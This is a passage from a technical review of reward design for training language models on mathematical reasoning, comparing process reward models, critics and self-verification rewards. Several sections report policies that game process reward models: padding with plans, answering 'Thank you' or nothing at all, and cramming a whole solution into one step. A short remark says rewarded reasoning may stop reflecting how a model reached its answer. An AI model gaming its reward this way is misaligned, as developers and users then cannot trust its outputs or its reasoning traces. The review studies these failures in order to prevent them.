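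A model that gets better at finding errors may not get much better at choosing correct answers. TIPS raised the reasoning model's ProcessBench score by 25 points, but when the same model had to pick the best of eight solutions, its accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Perfect selection would have reached 78.1%. Fan and colleagues used the grader only to pick answers in their main experiments and did not train a policy on its scores, so its value as a reward is still an open question.

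### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Summing suits a game where the aim is to collect as many points as possible, but in a mathematical argument nine good steps do not make up for one bad one. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing is the main reason policies learn to exploit process reward models.

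In an invented three-step attempt, the policy states a plan, makes a sign error, and then does routine arithmetic on the wrong equation. The PRM's scores can be negative, like those in Cheng and colleagues' work.

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States a plan | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| 2. Makes a sign error | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3. Routine arithmetic | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

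Under the sum, the plan gets 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.6 = +0.5 (ignoring the baseline for simplicity), so the policy becomes more likely to write plans like it. The penalty for attempting the calculation falls mostly on the calculation, so a policy can get a higher total by planning more and calculating less. Each further sentence of planning adds 0.8. A policy that writes three plans and stops gets 2.4, more than the 2.1 for a correct solution with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7.

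Cheng and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on summed scores. Training collapsed at step 25, and the policy learned to write thoughts about the problem without solving it. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before this training.

Summing step scores also magnifies the PRM's errors, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes. If each score has an independent error of about 0.2, the total for 25 steps has an error of about 1.

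Padding is mainly a problem with scores that rate each step on an absolute scale. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with a strong prover's probability of success after each step, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem after any number of rephrasings, so each one earned nearly the full reward. If the reward is instead the *change* in the prover's probability, a rephrasing earns nothing. The changes over an attempt add up to the final probability minus the initial one, however many steps there are. PRIME's log-ratios similarly add up to the predicted outcome of the whole attempt, so padding earns a reward only if it wrongly raises that prediction.

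### Taking the minimum

When developers use a PRM to choose among finished answers, they often rate each answer by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training used the sum instead, and their method, PURE, brings the two into line. The worst step and every step before it get the lowest score in the attempt, and the steps after it get zero. To do this without changing the rest of the training code, they transform each score r_i before the usual summation:

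$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. The experiments set the temperature T to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight in the three-step example on the sign error. The transformed scores are then close to 0, −0.9 and 0, and summing them from each step to the end gives the last column of the table.

Extra planning no longer earns more reward, because another step scored 0.8 can't raise the minimum. But the sound plan now gets −0.9, the same as the error. PURE therefore doesn't credit the good opening of a failed attempt, although such credit was one of the attractions of step-level feedback. It relies on comparison with other attempts to show that the opening was good. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is similar to how an outcome reward works.

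When training used the minimum step score, runs that had collapsed at training step 25 stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But when the PRM was the only source of reward, the policy still learned to exploit it at around training step 270, answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a one-line response that scores 0.8 has a minimum of 0.8 and beats a real solution whose weakest step scores 0.6. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every run that used only the PRM.

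Experiments with the baseline revealed another exploit. Subtracting the average score per step gave responses with more steps a larger deduction, so the policy learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step. The PRM then had only one step to grade, so it could no longer score parts of the solution separately.

A small number of answer checks did help. The team provided correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems and used the PRM as the only reward on the rest. The policy trained this way did not learn to exploit the PRM and ended with the best benchmark scores.

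An answer check does not prevent every failure, though. In another run with the PRM's rewards doubled, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. These responses passed the check, and the PRM did not penalize them because its training data contained no such text. The first one appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365.

### Keeping the scorer up to date

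A PRM learns from traces that an earlier model wrote. As the policy changes, its traces look less and less like those, and the PRM's scores become less reliable on the kinds of traces the policy now writes most often. One fix is to retrain the PRM during the run. Doing this with human labels or rollouts would take a great deal of labor or compute, but PRIME needs only outcome labels, which the training run already produces.

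Cui and colleagues compared a PRM that they trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples and then froze with PRMs that kept learning from the policy's latest attempts. They measured how often each could tell a correct attempt from a wrong one. The frozen PRM started out well but got worse as training went on, while the updated ones improved. The best policy came from using a PRM with no PRM training beforehand, which started as a copy of the policy's starting model and gave every token a reward of zero at first. They guess that this PRM benefited from learning only on the policy's own attempts.

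Of these methods, this one comes closest to step-level feedback fitted to a particular policy. The implicit PRM learns which tokens separate that policy's successes from its failures, although the fit is only partial because the reference model in the formula stays frozen. If the policy often drops signs in long rearrangements, the implicit PRM can learn to penalise that error. This information is stored in a second network and reaches the policy only as numbers that raise or lower token probabilities.

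### Limiting what the PRM decides

Some methods from 2026 keep the PRM but limit its role. Liu and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment with the openings of failed attempts, use the PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Steps before the error earn a reward, and the penalty applies from the error onwards. In the three-step example, the plan would get a positive reward and the sign error a negative one, which doesn't happen with either the sum or the minimum.

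Only the location of the first error the PRM flags then matters, not the size of its scores, and human readers can check that location. The method depends heavily on the PRM getting it right. If the PRM misses the sign error and flags a later line, training rewards the policy for the mistake, and if it flags a sound step, training penalizes the policy for good work. Differences between graders on ProcessBench are therefore more directly relevant here than for PRIME, whose kind of score does poorly on that test.

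*VeriGate* instead lets the outcome verifier, the program that checks the answer, control the influence of the step scores. A simple gate might allow positive step scores only in attempts with a correct final answer. "Thank you" would then get no reward, however highly the PRM rated it, and the PRM could only shift credit within successful attempts. But such a gate would also withhold credit from the good opening of a failed attempt, which Liu and colleagues want to reward. There seems to be a trade-off, since a PRM that can reward parts of a failed attempt can also reward the wrong parts.

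### Process and outcome rewards compared

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models under each of three reward schemes, using the same code and the same 8,000 or so problems. The first scheme used only answer checks, the second used only PRM scores combined by taking the minimum, and the third used PRM scores plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

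| Base model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on PRM scores alone and training on answer checks alone give about equal results, with differences from −0.3 to +1.8 points. Training on both gives the best results on all three models, with the largest lead, 5 points, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Nearly all of that lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the combined version scored 82.5% and the other two 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined version averages 46.0 and the version with only answer checks 45.3. The speed advantage looks more reliable. The versions with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as the version with only answer checks to reach the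 same accuracy on a standard set of 500 MATH problems.

The PRM-only results look better than they would be in practice for two reasons. First, Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, so a policy that later learned to write "Thank you" is judged by its performance before that. A developer would need answer checks to know when to stop training. Second, their PRM was trained on PRM800K, which covers 12,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH, and the policy's training problems also came from MATH. The PRM had therefore probably been trained on human-labelled solutions to many of the problems it was grading.

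PRIME's comparison is also fairly well controlled. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 240 steps with outcome rewards alone, and again with PRIME's token rewards added. The average score over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 36.9 with outcome rewards alone and 41.0 with PRIME. PRIME reached the same training reward in about 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer by the team's timings, so PRIME took about half the time overall. It still led by 3.7 points when they trained for 800 steps, and by 4.4 points when they sampled 16 attempts per problem instead of 4.

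PRIME's lead over training on outcome rewards alone depends partly on the quality of the baseline. On the five benchmarks in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the finished PRIME model averages 48.9, and their own model, trained only on answer checks, averages 48.3. This suggests that a well-tuned outcome reward can recover much of the difference. It doesn't refute PRIME's result, because the two teams started from the same base model but used different data and training recipes.

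Earlier experiments had similar results but are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with rewards at every step, and it reached 84.1% on grade-school problems and 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when it got a reward only at the end. But that final reward came from a learned model rather than a program that checked the answer, so both kinds of reward could be wrong. Setlur and colleagues report larger gains from their progress rewards, with accuracy more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards and about one-sixth as many samples needed. Their policies also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, probably because a promising step gets a reward even when the whole attempt fails.

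These results suggest that step-level rewards speed up learning and, more modestly, improve final accuracy, provided that the reward still includes answer checks. The faster learning could mean that the step scores gave the policy information that answer checks didn't, or only that they gave it the same information with less noise.

Rewarding the reasoning text also trains how that text reads. A policy may learn to write steps that the grader scores highly, which would make the trace weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Benchmark scores don't measure this problem. To avoid it, OpenAI keeps automated graders from seeing the reasoning (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, September 2026).

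## What does a critic learn about the policy it watches?

Developers train a critic on the same attempts and outcome rewards as the policy, so it needs no step labels. At each point in a trace, the critic estimates the continuation value, which is the policy's chance of success from there. Its score for a step is the change in that estimate from before the step to after it, whereas a PRM scores the step directly.

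### Learning to predict the reward

The usual critic is a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number in place of the probabilities for the next token. It reads the problem and the trace and produces an estimate at every token. Training adjusts the critic's weights φ to minimise the squared difference between these estimates and the final reward R:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V_\phi(s_t) - R \right)^2$$

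Here s_t is the prefix before token t, and T is the number of tokens. Every prefix in an attempt has the same target, so in the attempt with the sign error at step 6, the target is 0 for the five correct steps as well as for the wrong equation.

The critic can still learn to rate the two differently, because a squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. If the policy reached the same prefix 100 times and went on to succeed 60 times, the best prediction there would be 0.6. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TPPO* that the ideal solution of this regression is the continuation value under whichever policy generated the traces. In practice, a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones, and each attempt provides only a single 0 or 1 as a target.

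### From values to advantages

The change in the critic's estimate across one token gives the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

The reward r_t is 0 at every token except the last, and the value after the last token counts as 0. The name comes from temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions instead of waiting for the final result.

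Suppose the policy solves the algebra problem in a quarter of its attempts, so the value at the start is 0.25. This attempt starts better than most, and the value after step 5 is 0.6. The sign error lowers the value to 0.05, and the attempt ends with a wrong answer and a reward of 0. If we treat each stretch as a single move, the TD errors are +0.35 for the opening, −0.55 for the sign error and −0.05 for the remaining steps.

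These add up to −0.25, whatever the intermediate values are. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so this *telescoping sum* leaves only the final reward minus the starting value. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a credit budget. From this start, a failed attempt has −0.25 to divide among its steps and a successful one has +0.75. The critic's later estimates affect only each step's share. GRPO spreads the budget evenly. Ignoring its division by the standard deviation, each of ten equally long steps in the failed attempt gets a tenth of the −0.25.

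Most implementations of PPO, the standard method with a critic, turn TD errors into advantages by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). Without discounting of later rewards, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 to choose how much later TD errors count towards the credit for an earlier token. In the example:

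| Part of the attempt | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| Step 6 (sign error) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| Steps 7–10 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) explain in *GRPO-λ* that the choice of λ is a compromise between bias and variance. At λ = 0, a step's advantage depends entirely on the critic until the last token. If the critic wrongly puts the value after step 5 at 0.2, the sound opening gets a penalty, and averaging over more attempts doesn't remove the error.

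At λ = 1, the terms telescope to R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the value before the step. The critic then acts only as a baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so even a poor critic does not push training in the wrong direction on average. However, the estimates from single attempts are noisy. In the table, the good opening gets −0.25 because the policy made a mistake later. Its correct figure is +0.35, which emerges only as an average over many attempts. The value after the opening is 0.6, so six in ten attempts succeed and give the opening +0.75, while four in ten fail and give it −0.25.

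### A model of one policy's prospects

An accurate critic has to reflect facts about the policy as well as mathematics. In the earlier example, Model A rarely recovers from the sign error, while Model B rechecks its signs, so a critic that was right about Model A would be wrong about Model B. The same problem arises within a single training run. If Model A learns to recheck its signs, the value after step 6 rises, and a critic trained on the older attempts now underestimates it. Developers therefore keep training the critic on each new batch.

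General mathematical ability doesn't seem to be enough to predict whether a policy will succeed. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, gave GPT-5 partial solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, a far weaker model, and asked how likely that model was to finish correctly. GPT-5's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.164 against rollouts, or a typical error of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error fell to 0.129 when the prompt also gave the weaker model's size and average success rate and asked GPT-5 to infer its abilities from the partial solution. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the weaker model's own results reached 0.051. The comparison isn't clean, because that critic had also been trained to predict values and GPT-5 had not. But GPT-5 improved when it was given a few facts about the policy, which suggests that its errors came partly from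 not knowing the model it was judging.

What a critic learns is normally stored outside the policy, in a separate network that developers discard after training. Whether any of this knowledge also enters the policy's weights is a question for later. In discussions of privileged access, the critic counts as an outside observer, because it learns about the policy from a record of its behaviour. Accurate predictions by the critic would show that the policy's traces contain information about its chances of success, but not that the policy itself can use this information.

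### How accurate are critics?

Researchers test a critic by comparing its estimates with the results of rollouts. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH problems, sampling 256 continuations from each step to keep the standard error at or below 0.03. At best, about 65% of the critic's estimates came within 0.05 of the rollout average. The critic sometimes rated nearly hopeless positions as promising, and its errors grew along the trace. The team suspects that the critic had memorised openings, which resemble the training data, and failed to generalise to the more varied steps that follow.

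They then sampled five possible next steps from the same position and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did so about as often as random choice would. Yet the critic's estimates explained 70 to 90% of the variance in its targets, so it looked well trained by the usual measure. This can happen if most of the variance lies between problems, because a critic can then explain much of it by learning which problems the policy usually solves, even if it can't tell a good next step from a bad one.

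Newer models have given similar results. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with PPO and again used 256 rollouts per position as the reference. Near the end of a trace, the critic rated a prefix from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 78% of the time. But the correlation between step-by-step changes in its estimates and changes in the rollout values was close to zero for steps that analysed the problem and for steps that carried out the plan, which together made up about 90% of all steps.

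In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a test of these changes alone. At five points during the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they collected eight attempts at each of 64 problems. They ran 128 rollouts from nine evenly spaced positions in each attempt, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the rollout value between one position and the next. Guessing would be right half the time. The PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one trace, the policy went from a correct line to the false claim that "the only solution is x = 0". The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

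A further experiment by the same team makes it less likely that noise in the rollouts or a critic lagging behind a changing policy explains this. Noise was a concern because a measured change of one percentage point could easily have the wrong sign. The team froze the policy, trained an ordinary critic on it, and kept only changes larger than their estimated standard error. The critic still got the direction right only 51.2% of the time.

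These critics learn roughly how likely the policy is to solve a given problem and whether an attempt is going well overall. They learn very little about which step changed the odds, which is the information a critic was supposed to add. This may be partly because there is little to learn at most steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

### The case for dropping the critic

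Results like these make it hard to justify the memory and computation a critic needs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that the critic and the data its optimiser keeps take up 112 gigabytes of memory, which doubles the total. Shan and colleagues estimate that PPO with a critic as large as the policy needs 1.8 times as much computation per update as GRPO.

Parthasarathi and colleagues point out that a pretrained policy is already fairly competent when reinforcement learning begins, but its critic has not yet learned what the policy can do. Until it has, any λ below 1 adds the critic's errors to the policy updates.

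Leaving out the critic seems to do little harm. Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each ran their main mathematics experiments on two Qwen3 models. In every case, ordinary PPO scored 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points below GRPO, which has no critic. On a small Llama model that Wang and colleagues also tried, PPO was 2.7 points behind.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, offer a theoretical reason why training works without a critic. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each hidden state would affect the training objective, and passes this signal from later tokens to earlier ones through the model's attention layers. If text generation were smooth rather than a series of discrete choices, the signal would on average equal the slope of the value function, which is the direction to move a hidden state to raise the expected reward.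 Critic-free training would then still use information about value. For real models the result is only approximate, and the error grows with the policy's uncertainty about its next token. Even if the argument is right, the signal gives only the slope of the value function, so nobody could read from it that the chance of success after step 6 is 0.05.

The critic-free approach's main weakness is that GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, estimates the policy's chance of success only at the start of the problem. After step 5 of the example, the true value is 0.6, but the baseline is still 0.25. The fixed baseline doesn't bias the expected update, but it leaves noise that a good estimate would remove, and longer attempts have more of this noise.

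Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated values without a critic. Their method, VinePPO, stops at each step of a training attempt, samples nine continuations from the current policy, and uses their success rate as the value. Everything else is the same as in their PPO runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of better estimates. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth as many updates for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a bit over a third as many for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each update took longer, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy 3 times faster with the smaller model and 1.5 times faster with the larger one. Accurate values are therefore useful, but estimating them from sampled continuations takes more computation as attempts get longer. For attempts averaging about 2,000 tokens, Shan and colleagues estimate that even four continuations per step would take 4.3 times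 as much computation per update as PPO.

### Repairing the critic

Several teams argued in 2026 that critics fail for reasons that developers can fix, but they disagree about the reasons.

Wang and colleagues think the problem is the form of the prediction. An ordinary critic makes a fresh estimate at every token, so a change in value is the difference between two separate guesses. Their critic, TPPO, outputs the changes and adds them up. It works in log-odds, where Bayes' rule gives a simple expression for each change under a fixed policy:

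$$\log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

The right-hand side compares how often the policy writes the token y_t in attempts that eventually succeed and in attempts that eventually fail. In the algebra example, the fall from 0.6 to 0.05 lowers the odds of success from 1.5 to 0.053, so from that prefix the sign error must be 28.5 times as common among failures as among successes. The critic learns its increments from the same final rewards as before, and they need not match the true ratios.

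With the policy frozen, the new critic got the direction of the larger changes right 53.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Despite this low accuracy, policies trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher than those trained with PPO.

Such a small improvement in direction seems unlikely to explain gains of that size. In these runs λ was 1, so each advantage depended on the overall level of the critic's estimate, and the new critic's levels were closer to the rollouts at every position tested. The limited range of its estimates may also have helped. They always lie between 0 and 1, while an ordinary critic can predict 1.1 for an attempt that then succeeds, which turns the reward into a penalty. When the team limited an ordinary critic to the same range and changed its loss to match, validation accuracy partly recovered.

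Shan and colleagues attribute critics' errors to a lack of computation. An ordinary critic uses the same number of layers for every estimate, however hard the position is to judge, and results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than that. By this argument, a larger model shouldn't help much if its number of layers is still fixed. When the team trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on one frozen policy, ten times at each size, the errors were about the same at every size and varied widely from run to run.

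Their alternative, GenAC, is a *generative critic*, which writes out its reasoning first. The software cuts the policy's trace into segments of about 120 tokens. At the end of each one, the critic writes roughly 300 tokens of analysis and then a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10 to get the value estimate v. The critic learns by reinforcement learning too, with a reward of

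$$1 - (R - v)^2$$

This gives honest estimates the highest average reward. If the true chance is 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.76, while an estimate of 1 gets 0.60.

The generative critic had lower errors than an ordinary critic at every size, and its errors fell as the model grew. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for a random choice. Its advantage was larger on unfamiliar material. On the 2024 AIME, its mean squared error was about half that of the ordinary critic. In one attempt that Shan and colleagues describe, the critic's estimate dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy dismissed a valid solution, and its text identified the misconception. None of the methods described so far comes closer to telling a policy in words what it did wrong, but the policy's update uses only the critic's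 numbers, not its text.

Liang and colleagues argue that the critic lacks information. Their method, πPPO, shows it two other attempts at the same problem, each labelled as a success or failure. It uses one of each if the group contains both. If all the other attempts failed, the critic also gets the correct answer. The policy never sees any of this, so it works the same way during training and afterwards. At the last position tested, the πPPO critic's mean squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for PPO's critic. The correlation between predicted and measured changes rose from near zero to about 0.2, which is still low.

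These extra attempts would be useless to a perfect critic, because once the problem, the prefix and the policy are fixed, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of another. They help only because a real critic doesn't fully know the policy or the problem, so the improvement gives some idea of how much an ordinary critic fails to learn. It's less clear which kind of knowledge the attempts supply, since a correct attempt shows how to solve the problem and a failed one shows how this policy tends to go wrong. With the smaller model, giving the critic only the correct answer produced a policy that scored 45.6%, compared with 50.3% for the full method, so the attempts provide something beyond the answer. The team didn't test whether another model's attempts would work as well, which would have separated knowledge of this policy from knowledge of the problem.

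Li and colleagues estimate values without a learned critic. They compute the probability of each token in a trace twice, once normally and once with the correct answer in the prompt. A token that becomes more likely when the answer is known counts as evidence of success, and adding up this evidence in log-odds gives a running value with only one extra pass through the model. The method also needs the probability of each token in failed attempts, and it substitutes the token's ordinary probability. The substitution is least accurate when the chance of success is near one half, which is also where the method assigns the most credit. It also forces every token's advantage to have the same sign as the attempt's outcome, so the good opening of a failed attempt can't receive a positive advantage.

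### Do better critics train better policies?

The three repaired critics all led to higher scores than either GRPO or an ordinary critic. Each figure is an average accuracy over that team's own set of mathematics benchmarks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method and policy | GRPO | Ordinary critic | Repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| πPPO, Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 43.5 | 50.3 |
| πPPO, Qwen3-8B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
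| TPPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| TPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| GenAC, Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

Shan and colleagues report the smallest lead but did the most to account for chance variation. Their figures for GRPO and the ordinary critic are averages of three runs, and the best run with an ordinary critic reached 51.2. GenAC's 51.9 comes from a single run, so its advantage could be partly luck. That run also took about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, counting the preparation of the critic, and the team did not report how well GRPO does with the same amount of computation.

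The last row of the table makes TPPO's large gains look less impressive. Both teams trained Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on five of the same benchmarks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TPPO averages 46.7 on these benchmarks and GRPO averages 40.1. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO averages 46.1. The teams used different training problems and sampling settings, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a better critic may have made up for weaknesses in the rest of the training set-up.

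πPPO has perhaps the best answer to the complaint about cost. It needs no extra attempts, because the policy has already produced them for the update. Its critics can also be much smaller than the policy. With a critic of 0.6 billion parameters, the 4-billion-parameter policy still averaged 47.8%, more than with GRPO or with an ordinary critic of full size.

None of these scores can show that a critic has learned which steps matter. Parthasarathi and colleagues changed GRPO, without adding a critic, so that a token's weight depends on its position in the attempt and not on its content. They report an average gain of more than 3 points over GRPO, comparable to the gains from some of the repaired critics. Uneven credit can evidently help even when it contains no information about the policy's errors, so the comparisons with rollouts are much better evidence of what a critic has learned.

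## How can a model be rewarded for judging its own work?

With a self-verification reward, the policy model judges its own work instead of having a separate critic network judge it. After the model solves a problem, the software gives it the problem again along with its solution and prompts it to judge whether the solution is correct. This judgment, called the *verdict*, can be used in training in two ways.

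One way is to treat judging as a second task with a known answer. A program has already compared the solution with the reference answer and recorded a label c, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The verdict v earns a reward if it matches:

$$r_{\text{ver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

We can call a model's judgment of its own attempt a *checked verdict* when the model is rewarded for judging correctly. For an attempt with a sign error at step 6, "incorrect" earns 1 and "correct" earns 0. Most such methods train the model to solve and judge at the same time and add the two rewards, according to *FABSVer* (2026).

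The other way is to use the verdict as the reward for the solution, so that r = v. This *self-awarded reward* needs no reference answer, which makes it attractive for tasks where no program can check the result. But the attempt with the sign error then earns a reward of 1 whenever the model judges it correct.

Rewarding a model for correctly judging its own solution relies on the same answer check as the ordinary outcome reward, so it adds no new information about the problem. But it gives the model a new task, which is to predict the result of that check from the problem and its solution.

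### How much one verdict covers

Most methods ask the model for one verdict per solution. Suppose the model writes eight judgements of the attempt with the sign error, and five reject it while three approve it. If a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.625, so GRPO gives each rejection an advantage of +0.77 and each approval −1.29. A judgement that found the sign error gets the same +0.77 as one that wrongly objected to step 3. This is the same credit assignment problem, now within the text of the judgement. Generative PRMs that learn only from their final verdicts have the same weakness.

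*S²R* (2025) describes a somewhat finer design, in which a single trace alternates between "solve" and "verify" actions. Each solve action is an attempt at the problem, and the verify action after it ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the model finds a mistake, it tries again. An answer check can test the verdict on every attempt, so one trace can supply several checked verdicts, but each still covers a whole attempt.

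Mathematical proofs are harder to check because they have no final answer to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a proof verifier and added a second step, called meta-verification, to check whether the faults the verifier reports are real. It then trained the proof-writing model to find and fix problems in its own reasoning before finishing. So the outside check on the model's judgement is another learned model, which can also be wrong.

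*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) has the model reward itself and splits each verdict into a checklist. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", the model judges each requirement separately. A response that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 2/3. The checklist gives more detail than a single verdict, but its items are requirements for the finished response, not steps in the reasoning.

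None of these methods rewards a model for its verdicts on individual reasoning steps, probably because labels for steps are scarce. A program can check a final answer, but checking a verdict on a step requires a label for that step, which would again have to come from human labellers, rollouts or formal tools.

### Training on verdicts alone

The most direct way to test what judging teaches a model is to reward only judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. Both copies received 1,000 steps of GRPO on the same problem collection, with the same batch size and eight responses per prompt.

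For the judging copy, the current model wrote new solutions at every step and a program labelled them. The team discarded malformed and very long solutions, along with any problem on which every solution was wrong, and spread the remaining examples over many problems. They also balanced each batch so that half the solutions were correct. Because most solutions are wrong early in training, a model could otherwise have earned most of the reward by rejecting everything.

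The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model size | Accuracy after solving practice | Accuracy after judging practice | Tokens per trace after solving practice | Tokens per trace after judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

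Models rewarded for judging solutions, but never for solving problems, ended up about as good at solving them as models trained only to solve, and they wrote much shorter traces. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of model differed more on individual tests than on average. The models trained to judge scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, and 3.1 points higher on the 2024 AIME, but 5.6 points lower on AMC23 and 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME.

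Part of this surprising result may have a simple explanation. In the paper's notation, the judging prompt contains the problem and the model's final prediction but not the reasoning trace. A model that sees only a proposed answer has little choice but to solve the problem again and compare. Practice at judging would then be practice at solving problems, with a suggested answer that is wrong half the time.

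The solving baseline may also have been weak. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the same instruction-tuned models without further training and measured 61.0% on MATH500 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 73.8% for the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues' models scored 59.6% and 70.9% after 1,000 steps of solving practice. The two teams sampled at different temperatures, so small differences mean little. Solving practice does seem to have helped on harder problems such as those in AMC23, where the larger model scored 65.3%, compared with 50.6% for the untrained model in Liu, Liang and colleagues' test. But the baseline gained nothing on MATH500, one of the main benchmarks, which made it easier to match.

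Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to better error detection. They think the model has learned when a check is worth making, and so avoids "fake" checks that don't affect the answer. But their comparison doesn't include the trace lengths of the untrained models. Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards often lengthens traces, so practice at judging may simply have kept the traces closer to their original length.

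A further experiment gives better evidence of error detection. The team collected the 7-billion-parameter model's traces on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them into partial solutions containing mistakes. Each model then continued from these faulty openings. The model with judging practice reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model, while solving practice brought only a marginal improvement. Judging practice therefore raised the continuation value after an error, making the model more like Model B, which rechecks its signs. Judging whole solutions seems to have improved the model's behaviour in the middle of a trace, without any step-level reward. However, because GPT-4.1 inserted the mistakes, the experiment measures recovery from errors in general, not from the kinds the model itself tends to make.

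The verdicts were also useful after training. When the smallest model combined a majority vote over its answers with its own verdicts on them, its accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. The same procedure lowered the solving-only model's MATH500 score from 54.2% to 53.0%, as we would expect if its verdicts were mostly noise.

### Does solving practice teach a model to judge?

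Chen and colleagues' main claim is that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. To test whether learning to solve improves judging, they measured how accurately each model judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Untrained | After solving practice | After judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
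| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

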